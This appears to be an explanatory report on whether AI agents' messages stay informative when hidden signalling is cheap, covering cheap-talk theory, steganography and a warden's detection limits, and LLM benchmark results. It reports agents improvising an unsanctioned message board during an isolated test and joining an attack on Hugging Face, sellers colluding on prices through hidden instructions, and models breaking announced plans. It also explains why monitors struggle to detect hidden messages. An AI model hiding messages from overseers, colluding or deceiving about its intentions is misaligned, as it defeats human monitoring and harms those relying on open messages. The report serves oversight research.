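# When communication among AI agents stays informative if hidden signaling is cheap

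## Open messages, hidden messages and what it means to be informative

Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another, so that only a chosen reader knows the second one exists. It now matters for AI because AI agents (programs built on language models that pursue a task with little supervision) negotiate, trade and divide up work by writing to one another. The people responsible for these agents look for trouble largely by reading what the agents write. If an agent can hide a second message in an ordinary one with almost no effort, everyone else who relies on the ordinary message needs to know whether they can still learn anything true from it. Game theorists, who study the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have long studied when a listener should believe a speaker with its own interests.

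This report refers to four parties. The sender knows something about the world, called the state, and sends a message. The insider is a receiver who can read both the open message, meaning the plain sense of the words, and the hidden one. The outsider is a receiver who must also act on the message but can read only the open part. The observer, often called a warden or an auditor in the literature, reads the messages and may object to what the agents then do. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) puts these roles into a simulated market. One seller posts a remark about trading that all its rivals read, but for one partner the remark is also an instruction to hold or lower its price. The partner can follow the instruction because the two sellers share something the others lack, such as a key or a convention. A hidden channel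 is a way of passing information inside ordinary messages so that others don't see it.

Agents have already found ways to communicate that nobody intended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposedly isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents improvised the board from directory names in a shared software cache, making it a separate channel rather than a message hidden in open text. An operator can close or watch a separate channel, but a hidden message travels over the channel that the operator wants to keep.

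### Cheap talk, costly signals and babbling

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such messages can still matter because listeners respond to them, and those responses affect payoffs even though the talk itself does not directly do so.

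Their example is a firm, Rayco, that has to give Sally one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco considers the two equally likely. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. If she lied, she would land in a job she dislikes, and if Rayco ignored her, it would misplace her half the time. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is an equilibrium. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the version that economists use for messages. In every state, the sender picks the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. After every message, the receiver picks the best action given its beliefs. For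 any message the sender actually uses, those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

Sally's honest strategy is separating: she sends different messages in different states. If she sent the same message in both, she would be pooling. If we change one payoff so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco will have no reason to listen. This leaves a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them.

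Babbling is an equilibrium even when Sally and Rayco have no conflict of interest. If Rayco ignores Sally, she loses nothing by sending meaningless messages, and if her messages are meaningless, Rayco is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd between people who share a language, and for people they are probably right. But the theory shows only that honest talk can be an equilibrium in a given situation, not that the parties will reach it.

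In the theory, it also doesn't matter which words are used. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and she would still end up in the right job as long as Rayco knew the code. Hidden channels are possible for the same reason. The sender and the insider share a second code, which gives another meaning to words that everyone else reads under the first.

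A costly signal may work where talk fails. It is an act that shows a claim is true because the act is more costly for those whose claim is false. The textbook example is education. In the model in Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024), a worker of productivity θ who takes *s* units of schooling ends up with the wage minus *s*/θ, so schooling is less costly for more productive workers. For example, suppose two workers have productivities 1 and 2 (numbers chosen for this example), and employers pay 2 to anyone with one unit of schooling and 1 to anyone without.

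- The weaker worker gets 2 − 1 = 1 by studying and 1 by not studying, so there is no reason to pretend.
- The abler worker gets 2 − ½ = 1.5 by studying and only 1 otherwise, so that worker studies.

Employers learn the truth, and the abler worker pays half a unit for schooling that in this model teaches nothing.

### Two measures of informativeness

A message is informative if it changes what a rational receiver believes and does. A receiver's beliefs can change without its actions changing, so it helps to measure the two separately.

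Mutual information tracks beliefs. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between state and message, as Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines it for any two variables, is the uncertainty that the message removes:

I(θ; M) = H(θ) − H(θ | M)

The other measure is the gain in the receiver's expected payoff. Write *u*(*a*, θ) for what the receiver gets from action *a* in state θ. The gain is what the receiver can expect when choosing after the message, minus what it can expect when choosing without one:

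gain(M) = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, θ) | M] ] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, θ)]

Without a message, Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job and gets 1.5 on average. With an honest message, it gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2. An honest message is therefore worth 1 bit by the first measure and 0.5 by the second. Suppose instead that Sally's message is accurate only some of the time, at the same rate for either ability. Rayco should give her the demanding job only if it thinks high ability is more than 75% likely, because that job lowers its payoff by 3 if her ability is low and raises it by 1 if her ability is high. The figures in this table are calculated from Farrell and Rabin's payoffs.

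| How often Sally's word is right | Mutual information (bits) | Rayco's expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

At 70%, the message changes Rayco's beliefs but not what it does. An employer with different stakes might pay for the same message. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Mutual information qualifies because it is the gain in score for a forecaster who states probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability placed on the truth. Mutual information and decision value are therefore more closely related than they look, but a receiver with a particular decision to make should care about the gain in that decision.

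With a hidden channel, the score also depends on who is reading. Imagine two employers, each with Rayco's payoffs and Rayco's 50-50 beliefs, who read the same remark from Sally. The insider shares a secret K with her. The secret alone reveals nothing about her ability, but together with the remark it reveals her ability for certain. To anyone without K, the remark is equally likely whatever her ability. Again the calculation is made here:

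| Reader | Information about Sally's ability | Expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | I(θ; M \| K) = 1 bit | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Outsider | I(θ; M) = 0 bits | 1.5 | 0 |

Without K, the remark has no connection to ability, so no amount of cleverness helps this outsider. An outsider can also score zero when a connection does exist. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that a message can be rich in Shannon's sense (mutual information) and still be useless to a reader who cannot decode it, as a French text is to someone who reads only English. They therefore measure usable information, which is the gain in expected payoff that a given reader can get from the best decoding method available to it. This seems the better measure for AI agents, but it has the awkward consequence that the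 same message can score differently when the reader is more capable.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1984, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories added an observer to the theory with what he called the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads all their messages. In Cachin's version, the warden will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. They succeed if one can inform the other without arousing suspicion. Anwar and colleagues stress that the prisoners want secrecy only because it helps them escape. The value of a hidden message must therefore eventually show in what its receiver does.

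Cachin turned the warden's job into a statistical test. Innocent messages have some probability distribution P_C, messages with hidden content have a distribution P_S, and the warden must decide which of the two produced the message on the desk. The measure of how far apart they lie is the relative entropy:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(*m*) log₂ [ P_C(*m*) / P_S(*m*) ]

When the distributions are identical, D is zero and the hidden messages are undetectable, so the warden does no better than guessing, however many messages it reads. When D is small but positive, Cachin's bounds imply that a warden who never accuses the innocent must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), which is 93% for D = 0.1 bits (calculated here). Reading more messages then helps the warden. Over *n* independent messages, the best test's chance of missing shrinks roughly like 2^(−*n*D), which for the same D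 is about one in a thousand after 100 messages.

Hidden messages are provably impossible to detect whenever ordinary messages contain a minimum of randomness. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) takes this result from earlier work and shows that some protocols can still prevent hidden messages.

A hidden message is undetectable only relative to a particular set of innocent messages. Cachin concedes that scrambled bits would pass perfectly among random bits, but that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For language models, Anwar and colleagues note that nobody has a sample of reasoning known to be innocent, because collecting one would require already knowing which texts hide something, and normal reasoning varies a good deal from model to model. A real observer is therefore worse placed than Cachin's warden, who knows the distributions of both innocent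 messages and messages with hidden content.

None of this proves that current agents can write undetectable messages unaided. Anwar and colleagues describe early signs of this ability. In the experiments they review, models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text grew more complex.

### What "cheap" covers

Calling a hidden message cheap combines several claims, each of which can fail separately. One is that sending it does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff, as with any cheap talk. Another is that the open message loses no content. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, by Simmons, recounts an old result that supports this second claim. If a message has *m* bits of open content and *r* further bits that let the receiver check that it is genuine, the sender can use *l* of those *r* bits for a hidden message and keep all *m* bits of open content.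 The guarantee of authenticity is then weaker, because only *r* − *l* bits support it, but a reader interested only in the content would notice no difference.

The remaining claim is that the sender runs little risk of being caught. The expected penalty is the chance of an accusation times the severity of the punishment, so a harsh enough punishment can deter a sender even when the risk is small. This doesn't work when hidden messages are undetectable to an observer who only reads, because the chance of an accusation is then the same whether or not the sender hides anything, and a heavier punishment falls just as hard on the innocent. Preparing to send such messages still takes effort. Every scheme for undetectable messages between language models needs a resource that only the two parties share, as Denamganaï notes, and they must first obtain it. Copies of one model may start with an advantage.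 On the July message board, Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that looked too terse to make sense alone, possibly because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

How much the outsider still learns is a separate question from how much the insider gains, and the difference between their gains isn't enough to answer both. In the example of the two employers, the open message is noise, so the outsider gains nothing, while the insider gains 0.5. Suppose instead that Sally states her ability honestly in the open message, which is worth 0.5 to each employer, and hides another fact worth a further 0.5 to the insider. The insider's lead is still 0.5, but the outsider now learns the truth about Sally's ability. Simmons's result guarantees only that the open message has room for the truth. Whether the sender still wants to include it depends on incentives,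 and a sender who can reach the insider privately may no longer care what the outsider believes.

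## What a costless message can convey when nothing is hidden

To know how much information a hidden channel keeps from outsiders, we first need to know how much a costless message could tell them without one. With one set of payoffs Sally told the truth, and with another Rayco had no reason to listen. Many senders fall between these two cases, wanting roughly what the receiver wants but somewhat more of it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a sender can convey, and its model is still the usual starting point for work on cheap talk.

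Imagine that one agent has inspected a computing job and knows what share θ of a fixed budget the job needs. A second agent decides what share *a* to allot. Before it hears anything, it considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the version of the model that most applications use, the payoffs are:

receiver: −(*a* − θ)²

sender: −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

The receiver wants to allot θ, and the sender wants it to allot θ + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. If *b* = 0.12, the sender wants every job to get 12 percentage points more of the budget than it needs. Both sides know the bias and the payoffs, but only the sender knows θ. Because losses grow with the square of the error, a receiver who is unsure of θ does best by allotting the average of the values of θ that remain possible, weighted by their probability.

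### Why the whole truth fails

If the receiver believed every report, a sender whose job needs 0.40 would report 0.52 and get exactly what it wants. If the receiver subtracted 0.12 from each report, the sender would report 0.64 instead. The same problem arises with any code that reveals θ exactly, because the receiver allots θ and the sender does better by sending the message for a job that needs more. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium only when *b* = 0.

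This argument needs states that are arbitrarily close together. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a variant with three equally likely states, 0, ½ and 1, and a bias below ¼. A sender in state 0 then wants the receiver to choose an action below ¼, which is closer to 0 than to ½, so it gains nothing by claiming that the state is ½. Full truth-telling is an equilibrium again because the gaps between states are large relative to the bias.

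When θ can take any value, messages have to be coarse. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) prove this for general payoffs, and the steps are easy to follow with the squared losses used here. Suppose the sender can bring about two actions, *a* and a higher one *a*′.

1. The sender prefers whichever is closer to its target, θ + *b*. At some state θ\* the target lies exactly halfway between them, and the sender is indifferent.
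2. Above θ\* the sender never chooses *a*. A receiver who responds with *a* therefore knows that the state is at most θ\*, so *a* itself is at most θ\*.
3. The halfway point is θ\* + *b*, which is at least *b* above *a*. So *a*′ is at least 2*b* above *a*.

Only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1 if any two must be at least 2*b* apart, so the receiver will respond in only a handful of ways, however many messages the sender can choose from. The states that lead to any one action form an unbroken interval, because the sender always picks the action nearest its target, which rises steadily with θ.

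### How long each interval is

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use the model to test language models, set out the algebra. Let the intervals run from *t*₀ = 0 to *t*₁, from *t*₁ to *t*₂, and so on up to *t*_N = 1. A receiver who learns only that θ lies in the *j*-th interval allots its midpoint, *a*_j = (*t*_{j−1} + *t*_j)/2. A sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred one, so would senders just across the line, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. Its target is therefore halfway between the two actions:

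*t*_j + *b* = (*a*_j + *a*_{j+1})/2

Putting in the midpoints and rearranging gives:

*t*_{j+1} − *t*_j = (*t*_j − *t*_{j−1}) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before, so low claims are more precise than high ones. A sender that wants to look needy is easy to believe when it admits to needing little. A claim of great need has to cover so many states that senders whose need falls just below that range have no reason to make it.

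The lengths must add up to 1. If the first interval has length ℓ and there are N of them, then Nℓ + 2*b*N(N − 1) = 1, so

ℓ = [1 − 2*b*N(N − 1)] / N

This length has to be positive, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2*b*). The largest N that satisfies the condition is

N\* = ⌈ −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

### A bias of 0.12

When *b* = 0.12, N(N − 1) must be below 4.17, so there can be at most two intervals (2 × 1 = 2, but 3 × 2 = 6). The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. In effect, the sender can say only whether the job needs less or more than 0.26. The receiver allots 0.13 if the message is "less" and 0.63 if it is "more".

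A sender whose job needs exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between the 0.13 it gets by reporting a low need and the 0.63 it gets by reporting a high one, so either message serves it equally well. If the job needs 0.20, the sender wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it reports a low need. If the job needs 0.30, the sender wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it reports a high need. Both reports are true, and neither sender would gain by switching.

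A more even split at 0.5 would not last. The receiver would allot 0.25 or 0.75, and every sender whose job needs between 0.38 and 0.5 would report a high need. Once the receiver noticed, it would read "low" as below 0.38 and allot 0.19 or 0.69, and senders with needs between 0.32 and 0.38 would switch too. The cutoff would keep falling toward 0.26, halving the remaining distance each round (calculated here).

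For several levels of bias, the next table shows the equilibrium with the most intervals. The intervals and losses come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues. A receiver's loss is its average squared error. The last column, calculated for this report, is the mutual information between state and message.

| Bias | Most intervals | Upper ends of the intervals | Receiver's loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
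| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737, 1 | 0.0033 | 2.55 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51, 1 | 0.0132 | 1.53 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347, 1 | 0.0263 | 1.01 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 1 | 0.0352 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0 |

The number of intervals is at best a rough guide to how much the messages convey. At a bias of 0.04, for example, the sender uses the lowest of its four messages for only 1% of jobs. The bias must also shrink quickly for messages to become more precise. By the formula for N\*, a hundred intervals would need a bias below about 0.00005.

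An equilibrium with two intervals exists only if *b* < ¼. When *b* is ¼ or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver allots 0.5 whatever it hears. The agents still agree that needier jobs should get more, but a sender who wants an extra quarter of the whole budget for every job can't convey even that a job is small.

Coarse talk hurts the sender too. At *b* = 0.12 its average loss is 0.0496, but it would be only 0.0144 if the sender were bound to tell the exact truth. The sender would therefore commit to telling the truth before seeing the job. Once it has seen the job, it would rather exaggerate, and because the receiver knows this, both end up worse off.

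Cheap talk can't convey anything if the sender wants the same action in every state, as Sally did when the demanding job paid better. Sobel's notes give talk about quality as another example. If a selling agent wants the highest price for anything it sells, its cheap talk about quality conveys nothing, however small its stake.

### One bias, several equilibria

The table shows the most a message can convey in equilibrium at each bias. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every bias in the table, for the same reason it was between Sally and Rayco.

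Crawford and Sobel proved that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from 1 to N\*. Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repaired without changing the theorem. For the payoffs used here, the algebra above is enough to show the result. At *b* = 0.04 there are four equilibria, and the receiver's loss is 0.0833 with babbling, 0.0224 with two intervals, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four (the two middle figures are calculated here). Most of the benefit comes from moving from babbling to any informative equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the sender and receiver will play an informative one.

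Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, distinguish this troublesome kind of multiplicity, where equilibria differ in which action follows which state, from two harmless kinds. In one, equilibria differ only in how the receiver would respond to messages that nobody sends, which has no observable effect. In the other, they differ only in the words the parties use for the same thing, like Sally's "swordfish" and "sauerkraut".

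Economists often call the equilibrium with N\* intervals the most informative one. Chen and colleagues find the name misleading, because adding intervals also moves the old boundaries. At *b* = 0.04, the two-interval equilibrium has its boundary at 0.42, while the four-interval equilibrium has boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The receiver in the model does better with four intervals, but another reader of the same messages who needed to know only whether θ was above 0.42 would do better with two.

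### Which equilibrium to expect

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under conditions this example meets, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the sender learns the state. If they could agree at that point on how to communicate, they would presumably choose that equilibrium.

By the time the sender speaks, though, it knows the state and may no longer agree. Chen and colleagues note that whenever there are several equilibria, some sender gets its favorite action from babbling. At *b* = 0.12, this is the sender whose job needs 0.38. It wants 0.5, which babbling gives it, while the informative equilibrium gives it 0.63. Every sender whose job needs between 0.195 and 0.445, a quarter of all cases, prefers babbling (calculated here).

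The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling. They limit what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. When messages are free, a babbling sender can choose at random among all of them, so no message is unexpected.

#### Farrell's new words

In *Credible neologisms in games of communication* (1985), Joseph Farrell started from the observation that speakers share a language before the game begins. A neologism is a message that nobody uses in the equilibrium but whose literal meaning is clear. It is credible if the senders it truthfully describes are exactly the ones who would gain if the receiver believed it. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Farrell proposed rejecting any equilibrium that a credible neologism could upset.

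Babbling fails this test at *b* = 0.12. Suppose that the receiver is allotting 0.5 to everything and a sender announces, "This job needs less than 0.173." If the receiver believes it, it allots 0.087. A sender whose job needs exactly 0.173 wants 0.293, which is equally far from 0.087 and from 0.5. Every sender below that point gains from the announcement and every sender above it would lose, so the receiver has good reason to believe it. (These numbers and the next ones are calculated here.)

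The informative equilibrium also fails, because of the neologism "This job needs more than 0.593". If the receiver believes it, the sender gets an allotment of 0.797 instead of 0.63, and exactly the senders whose jobs need more than 0.593 prefer that. So no equilibrium survives at this bias. Chen and colleagues report that none survives in any case of this example with more than one equilibrium. At *b* = 0.3, even babbling, the only equilibrium, fails the test because of the claim "This job needs more than 0.267".

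Farrell's test therefore gives a good reason to doubt babbling but doesn't predict what will replace it, seemingly because it checks only whether a new phrase would work the first time. If senders above 0.593 regularly used their new phrase, "more than 0.26" would come to mean a narrower range, the receiver would respond to it differently, and other senders would change their messages in turn. At a bias of 0.12, three messages can't all keep distinct meanings.

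The idea has some support from experiments with people. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passed Farrell's test. When senders departed from an equilibrium, the credibility of the available neologism helped predict how they departed.

#### The sender with the least to claim

Chen and colleagues propose a milder test, "no incentive to separate" (NITS). An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its state.

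At *b* = 0.12, a sender whose job needs nothing wants 0.12. If the receiver knew the truth, it would allot 0, missing the sender's target by 0.12. Under babbling, the receiver allots 0.5 and misses by 0.38, so this sender would prefer that the receiver knew the truth, and babbling fails the test. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver allots 0.13 and misses by only 0.01, so that equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove that some equilibrium always passes in Crawford and Sobel's model. Under a regularity condition that the uniform example meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Without that condition, several equilibria may pass. In their three-state variant, babbling fails, but a fully revealing equilibrium and a partly revealing one both pass.

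One reason to require that an equilibrium satisfy NITS is that a sender may be able to prove that its state is no higher than it really is. For example, a committee that meets behind closed doors can't prove that it deliberated the whole time, but by announcing a decision it proves that it deliberated no longer than the meeting lasted. Allowing such proof removes every equilibrium that fails NITS and creates no new ones, even though senders in this model usually want to seem higher. If senders could instead prove that their state was at least as high as it is, those with the highest state would do so, then those with the next highest, and so on until every sender had revealed the truth.

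Another argument considers talk that is almost cheap, either because there is a small chance that the sender is always honest and a small chance that the receiver is always credulous, or because lying costs the sender a little. Chen and colleagues show that as these departures from cheap talk shrink to zero, the equilibria they study approach ones that pass NITS. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, had similarly found that small lying costs favor the most informative equilibrium and undermine babbling, unless babbling is the only equilibrium.

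These results cover only equilibria in which senders in higher states send higher messages. Chen and colleagues report that without this restriction, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game survives the addition of a small chance of honest senders and credulous receivers. With lying costs, they don't know whether the result holds without the restriction.

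Chen and colleagues also apply NITS to a bargaining model by Steven Matthews, in which one party makes a proposal and the other, whose preferences are private, may veto it. The party with the veto can send a message before the proposal, but no equilibrium has more than two meaningful messages. When there are two, that party either says it will accept the proposer's favorite outcome or asks for a compromise, which it may still reject. If preferences are quadratic and all types are equally likely, NITS selects the two-message equilibrium over babbling whenever the two-message equilibrium exists.

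#### Learning to talk

Gordon and colleagues make the role of order explicit by assuming that both parties know a ranking of the messages, that the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state, and that the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. Under the same regularity condition, the parties reach the equilibrium with the most intervals if each repeatedly chooses its best response to what the other just did. They also reach it by reasoning alone if they keep discarding strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another.

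An example with two words, "low" and "high", shows the adjustment at *b* = 0.12 (calculated here). If every sender starts by saying "high", the word conveys nothing and the receiver allots 0.5. By assumption, the receiver treats the unused word "low" as coming from a job that needs nothing, so it would allot 0. Senders whose jobs need less than 0.13 then prefer "low". As the receiver and senders keep adjusting, the boundary between the two words moves to 0.195, then 0.2275, and on toward 0.26. If every sender starts by saying "low" instead, the boundary falls to 0.63, then 0.445, and approaches 0.26 from above.

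When many ranked words are available, senders use only the highest ones in the selected equilibrium. Senders with an upward bias exaggerate, and the intended receivers allow for it, so they are not fooled. A reader who took the words at face value would be wrong about the state.

This argument gives the best reason of these to expect informative talk, because it describes how the parties might get there. But its main assumption, that they keep to the order, is a strong one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that breaking the order can sometimes be a best response, even to a partner who respects it. Two agents that write in English at least start with a shared ranking of "low" and "high", but only experiments can show whether they keep to it when one of them gains by exaggerating.

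## What language models do when talk is costless

According to the theory, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can convey only whether the state is below or above 0.26. Language models acting as senders convey far more. But when agents announce what they will do and then act, some models nearly always do something other than what they announced. Both results depend heavily on the game and on who is listening, so neither establishes how honest the models are.

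### Senders that reveal too much

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave each model the state, its bias and both payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, then added four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model received the same 200 states at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One prompt gave only the rules, another instructed the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third described accurate and honest communication as important. Two later prompts and a rerun of one model at higher reasoning effort brought the total to 39,569 calls.

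To score the messages, the researchers sorted the states into 20 equal bins. They then worked out what action a receiver would infer from each message and measured how much information that action gave about the state's bin, as a share of the maximum. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The scores exclude Llama, which broke the required message format 16.4% of the time.

| Bias | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss |
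|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

As the theory predicts, the models' messages become less informative as the bias grows. But at a bias of 0.12, they still convey about four and a half times as much information as messages in the most informative equilibrium. Whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty made almost no difference.

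In most messages, the model reported the state plus its bias. A model that saw 0.40 and had a bias of 0.12 would typically write 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of the exact sum. A third of those reports were responses to the honesty prompt, so models must have added the bias even after reading that accuracy was important.

People also reveal more than they would in equilibrium, a result that Hasani Balyani and colleagues note has been found repeatedly in laboratory experiments. The same behavior in language models therefore isn't by itself evidence of anything special about how they learn.

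### Why "state plus bias" is not an equilibrium

A receiver who knows the rule can subtract the bias and recover the state exactly. The sender would then gain by exaggerating more, as with any fully revealing rule, so this rule can't be part of an equilibrium.

The models never had this incentive to exaggerate, because the benchmark had no receiver who reacted to one message at a time. The researchers first collected all the messages, then used the whole set to estimate which state each message implied. That step removes any constant exaggeration, so if every sender had added 0.24, the estimated receiver would have subtracted 0.24.

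In effect, this lets the sender commit to a rule that covers every state, which it normally can't do in cheap talk, and the receiver adapts to that rule. A sender in that position does best by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness would not have benefited the sender in their setting, so the benchmark can't show what the models would do where it would.

It's also unclear whether the messages were honest. A bare "0.52" could be a false report of the state or an open request for an allotment of 0.52. It is also what a sender should write to a receiver who believes every number. Even without knowing the motive, a receiver who took every such message at face value would have an average squared error of at most 0.12², or 0.0144, which is lower than the 0.0352 that a fully rational receiver gets in equilibrium.

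### Vagueness on request, and an error in reading it

A fourth prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The reasoning models then often named the exact equilibrium interval containing the state. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

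To test whether the models were working out the intervals or just following the hint, the researchers used a fifth prompt that overstated the number of intervals by two. No equilibrium has that many intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 tended to write labels such as "Interval 9". So only Gemini showed evidence of checking the hint, and it may have learned the standard formula from its training data.

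The researchers' software at first hid these results. It fitted a straight line from the first number in each message to the state, which works when every message is a bare number. But it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, yet the program scored it 0.170 and counted only two intervals.

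The repaired program handles each kind of message separately, reading a stated interval as its midpoint and a label as a category. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The researchers also searched the raw text for correct intervals, a check that involves no estimation. They found that the program that counted intervals was also faulty, because it could never have reported more than two.

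The results for the first three prompts still hold after these corrections, since nearly all of those messages were bare numbers. Even there, a program that compared messages by their general meaning wrongly classified almost complete revelation as near-babbling, because it couldn't recover the numbers' values. An observer who measures open messages with the wrong decoder can make the same mistake.

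### Announcements that agents do not keep

When agents announce their plans, the hidden fact is what they intend to do, rather than a number as in the sender's game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such announcements with GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, and chose its action after reading the other announcements. It then rated how much it trusted each of the others. The researchers ran 126 setups 20 times each.

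In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill evenly. If all order the cheap meal, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one diner orders the expensive meal, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. Each diner therefore always does better by ordering the expensive meal. Whatever a diner plans to order, it wants the others to order the cheap meal, so its promise to order the cheap meal too should convince nobody.

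In groups of five copies, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game by promising the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. Llama broke 98.4% by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. The Llama agents earned 2.99 each and the GPT agents 2.00. A high rate of broken announcements is therefore weak evidence that anyone was harmed, and it doesn't measure how informative the announcements were. If agents nearly always announce the same thing, their announcements carry almost no information, true or false. But if an agent's announcements varied and it reliably did the opposite of what it announced, a listener could learn as much from it as from an honest agent.

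No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude always acted as it had announced in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must give up some reward or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 was also most reliable in Weakest Link, where it broke 15.3%. This fits the theory, because the agents in that game share an interest in coordinating. Llama's results fit less well, because it was most reliable in the Tragedy of the Commons, where agents are tempted to overfish a shared lake.

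In the setups where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also generated text and may not reflect what drives the model. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the agent that the two could differ.

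Some agents became more truthful with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first they promised to order the cheap one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. Their announcements had become reliable to an outsider, but the agents were no more cooperative than before.

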